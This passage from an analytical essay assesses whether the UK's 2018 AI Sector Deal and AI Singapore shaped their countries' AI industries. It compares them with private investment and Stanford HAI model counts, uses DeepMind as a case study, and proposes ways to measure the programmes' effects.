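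The deal came too late to explain the sixfold rise in investment. Growing sixfold in five years means growing about 43% a year. At that steady rate, investment would have more than quadrupled by the end of 2017, with almost two-thirds of the increase already made. The deal followed in late April 2018. It can have contributed little even to the rest of the increase, because investors negotiate for months before they put money in, and the first doctoral students had not yet started.

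The figure in the update came from Tech Nation, the support network that had been promised £21 million under the deal. Tech Nation had an interest in showing that the industry was thriving, though the figure may still be right.

The success of the UK's AI industry may have prompted the government's strategy rather than resulted from it. Ministers drew heavily on people who had already succeeded. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis advised the Office for AI, and his fellow co-founder Mustafa Suleyman sat on the AI Council.

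#### DeepMind as a test case

DeepMind is the best-known AI company to come out of the UK. Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, three years before the Industrial Strategy. The strategy therefore had no effect on its creation or sale.

The deal opened by listing DeepMind, SwiftKey and Babylon as big names already based in the UK. American companies owned the first two by then (Microsoft had bought SwiftKey in 2016), and Babylon, a digital health company, collapsed in 2023. The list was a fair sign of British talent but a poor guide to which companies would stay successful and British-owned.

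DeepMind also shows how much a count of models depends on who gets the credit. Stanford HAI includes DeepMind's work under Google, which had 14 notable models in 2025. DeepMind is headquartered in London and staff there work on Google's models, but the UK's total for the year was one, so most of the 14 must count as American. The UK would rank much higher if models were counted by where researchers work, but not if they were counted by who owns the results and can decide where to use them.

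Universities with long-term public funding helped to produce DeepMind's founders. Hassabis and Legg met at University College London, where Hassabis had taken a doctorate. American investors and then Google paid for most of the company's growth. DeepMind's history is therefore a reason to fund good research departments steadily, and not to expect results from a five-year programme within five years.

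#### Influence on rules

In 2023 the UK held the first international summit on AI safety and was among the first countries to set up a public institute to test advanced models. That year it came second in the policy and public debate section of Stanford's AI ranking, with 60 points to the US's 63, but was not in the top four for innovation.

The 2018 deal's contribution in this field was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It included neither the summit nor the institute. At most, the deal helped to keep a group of officials and experts working on the subject.

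### Public money next to private money

Even in 2018, the public sums were small compared with what one company could spend. DeepMind lost about £470 million that year, and Google's parent company covered the loss. The deal provided about £63 million a year in new public money for the whole country, less than a seventh of DeepMind's loss.

In 2023 UK start-ups raised more than 40 times the AI Sector Deal's annual new public money, and Singapore's raised about 50 times AI Singapore's annual budget. These totals leave out what Google and other large firms spent on their own research, so the real gap between private and public money was wider.

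American investment then grew rapidly. The next table compares the public commitments with the $285.9 billion that US companies raised in 2025, or about $33 million an hour. The conversions use rounded exchange rates from the time of each announcement.

| Public commitment | Approximate value | Equivalent time at the US rate of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Singapore, five years | $107m | A little over 3 hours |
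| UK deal, newly allocated public money | $440m | About 14 hours |
| UK deal, all public money | $920m | About 28 hours |
| Singapore, AI research, computing and talent, 2017 to 2030 | $2bn | Less than 3 days |

The programmes can still be useful despite this comparison. Private investors put money where they expect a profit, and much of it now goes into data centres. A doctorate or a small firm's first AI project costs very little by comparison. But a government that spends in five years what investors elsewhere spend in a day can't decide which companies build the leading models.

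### What programmes of this size can change

The sceptics' best evidence is that, of the 102 notable models from 2025 that Stanford HAI sorted by type of organisation, industry alone produced 93 and universities alone produced two. Oxford University helped produce 17 notable models between 2014 and 2025, which puts it among the 20 most productive organisations in the world. Such academic strength mattered more when a university team could still afford to train a leading model. Most of the UK's public research money went to universities, so by this measure the country was supporting the part of the field that was about to lose its lead.

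South Korea is a partial exception. It has fewer people than the UK but produced eight notable models in 2025, four of them from the research arm of the electronics company LG. A medium-sized country can evidently keep producing notable models if it has large companies willing to fund them. Neither Singapore's programme nor the UK's was designed to create such companies, and it is doubtful that either could have.

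Supporters can reply that building models was never the aim. A country needs people who can adapt AI to local problems, and foreign companies often open offices where such people live. One example in the deal is Beyond Limits, a Californian AI company that chose the UK as its international base and centred it on the Cambridge area, where ministers pointed to "a deep pool of AI and data science talent". Training can add to this kind of talent, although in this case it already existed.

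Singapore's high number of AI researchers per head also fits this argument. But Switzerland shares the lead and had no programme like AI Singapore, which suggests that good universities and high pay matter at least as much. Competition for talent has also eased somewhat, for reasons neither government controls. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen by 89% since 2017, so other countries may now attract or keep people who would once have gone there.

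Singapore's recent decisions suggest that its government has accepted the limits. *Singapore's AI bet shifts from model race to deployment* (Yu, 2026) describes a move from small trials towards wide use by companies and reliable access to computing. In October 2026 the government announced help for an initial 24 "Champions of AI", practical workshops for small firms, and shared AI tools for manufacturing, trade and logistics, according to *Singapore unveils new initiatives to help companies harness AI* (Subhani, 2026).

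The champions include DBS, Singapore Airlines and other large companies that could probably pay for this themselves. There is a stronger case for public funding of the workshops, which more than 280 small businesses attended in the first round.

The same announcement included an initial S$150 million for using AI to develop new materials, as much as AI Singapore's entire original budget. Concentrating money on one field in this way gives the government a better chance of affecting who leads in that field than spreading it across all of AI would.

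#### What evidence would settle it

National totals are too erratic to show the effect of a small programme. A Chinese index of 46 countries raised the UK's score for AI venture capital by nearly 35 points for 2025 alone, as 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, reported. When a few very large deals can do that in a year, a programme worth about 2% of private investment will not be visible in the total. Researchers would learn more from these comparisons:

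- **Foreign firms' choices.** For each AI office that a foreign company has opened in London or Singapore since 2018, count how many of its first 50 technical staff came through a publicly funded doctorate, course or apprenticeship. If the share is close to zero, the training did not attract the firm. Companies that considered the city and went elsewhere should be part of the study too.
- **Use by firms.** Ask the same questions in both countries every year, and compare industries that got help early with similar ones that did not. If finance and healthcare in Singapore adopted AI no faster than other industries with as much data and money, the early projects probably had little effect beyond the firms that took part.
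- **Skilled people.** Compare the growth in AI specialists per head since 2017 with growth in countries that started from a similar level, such as Switzerland. Singapore's present rank can't show this, because it may have ranked almost as high before the programme began.
- **Founders.** Record where the founders of successful AI companies trained and who paid. This takes the longest. Students from the UK's first doctoral centres began to finish only in about 2023, and DeepMind was eight years old when ministers cited it as proof of the country's strength.
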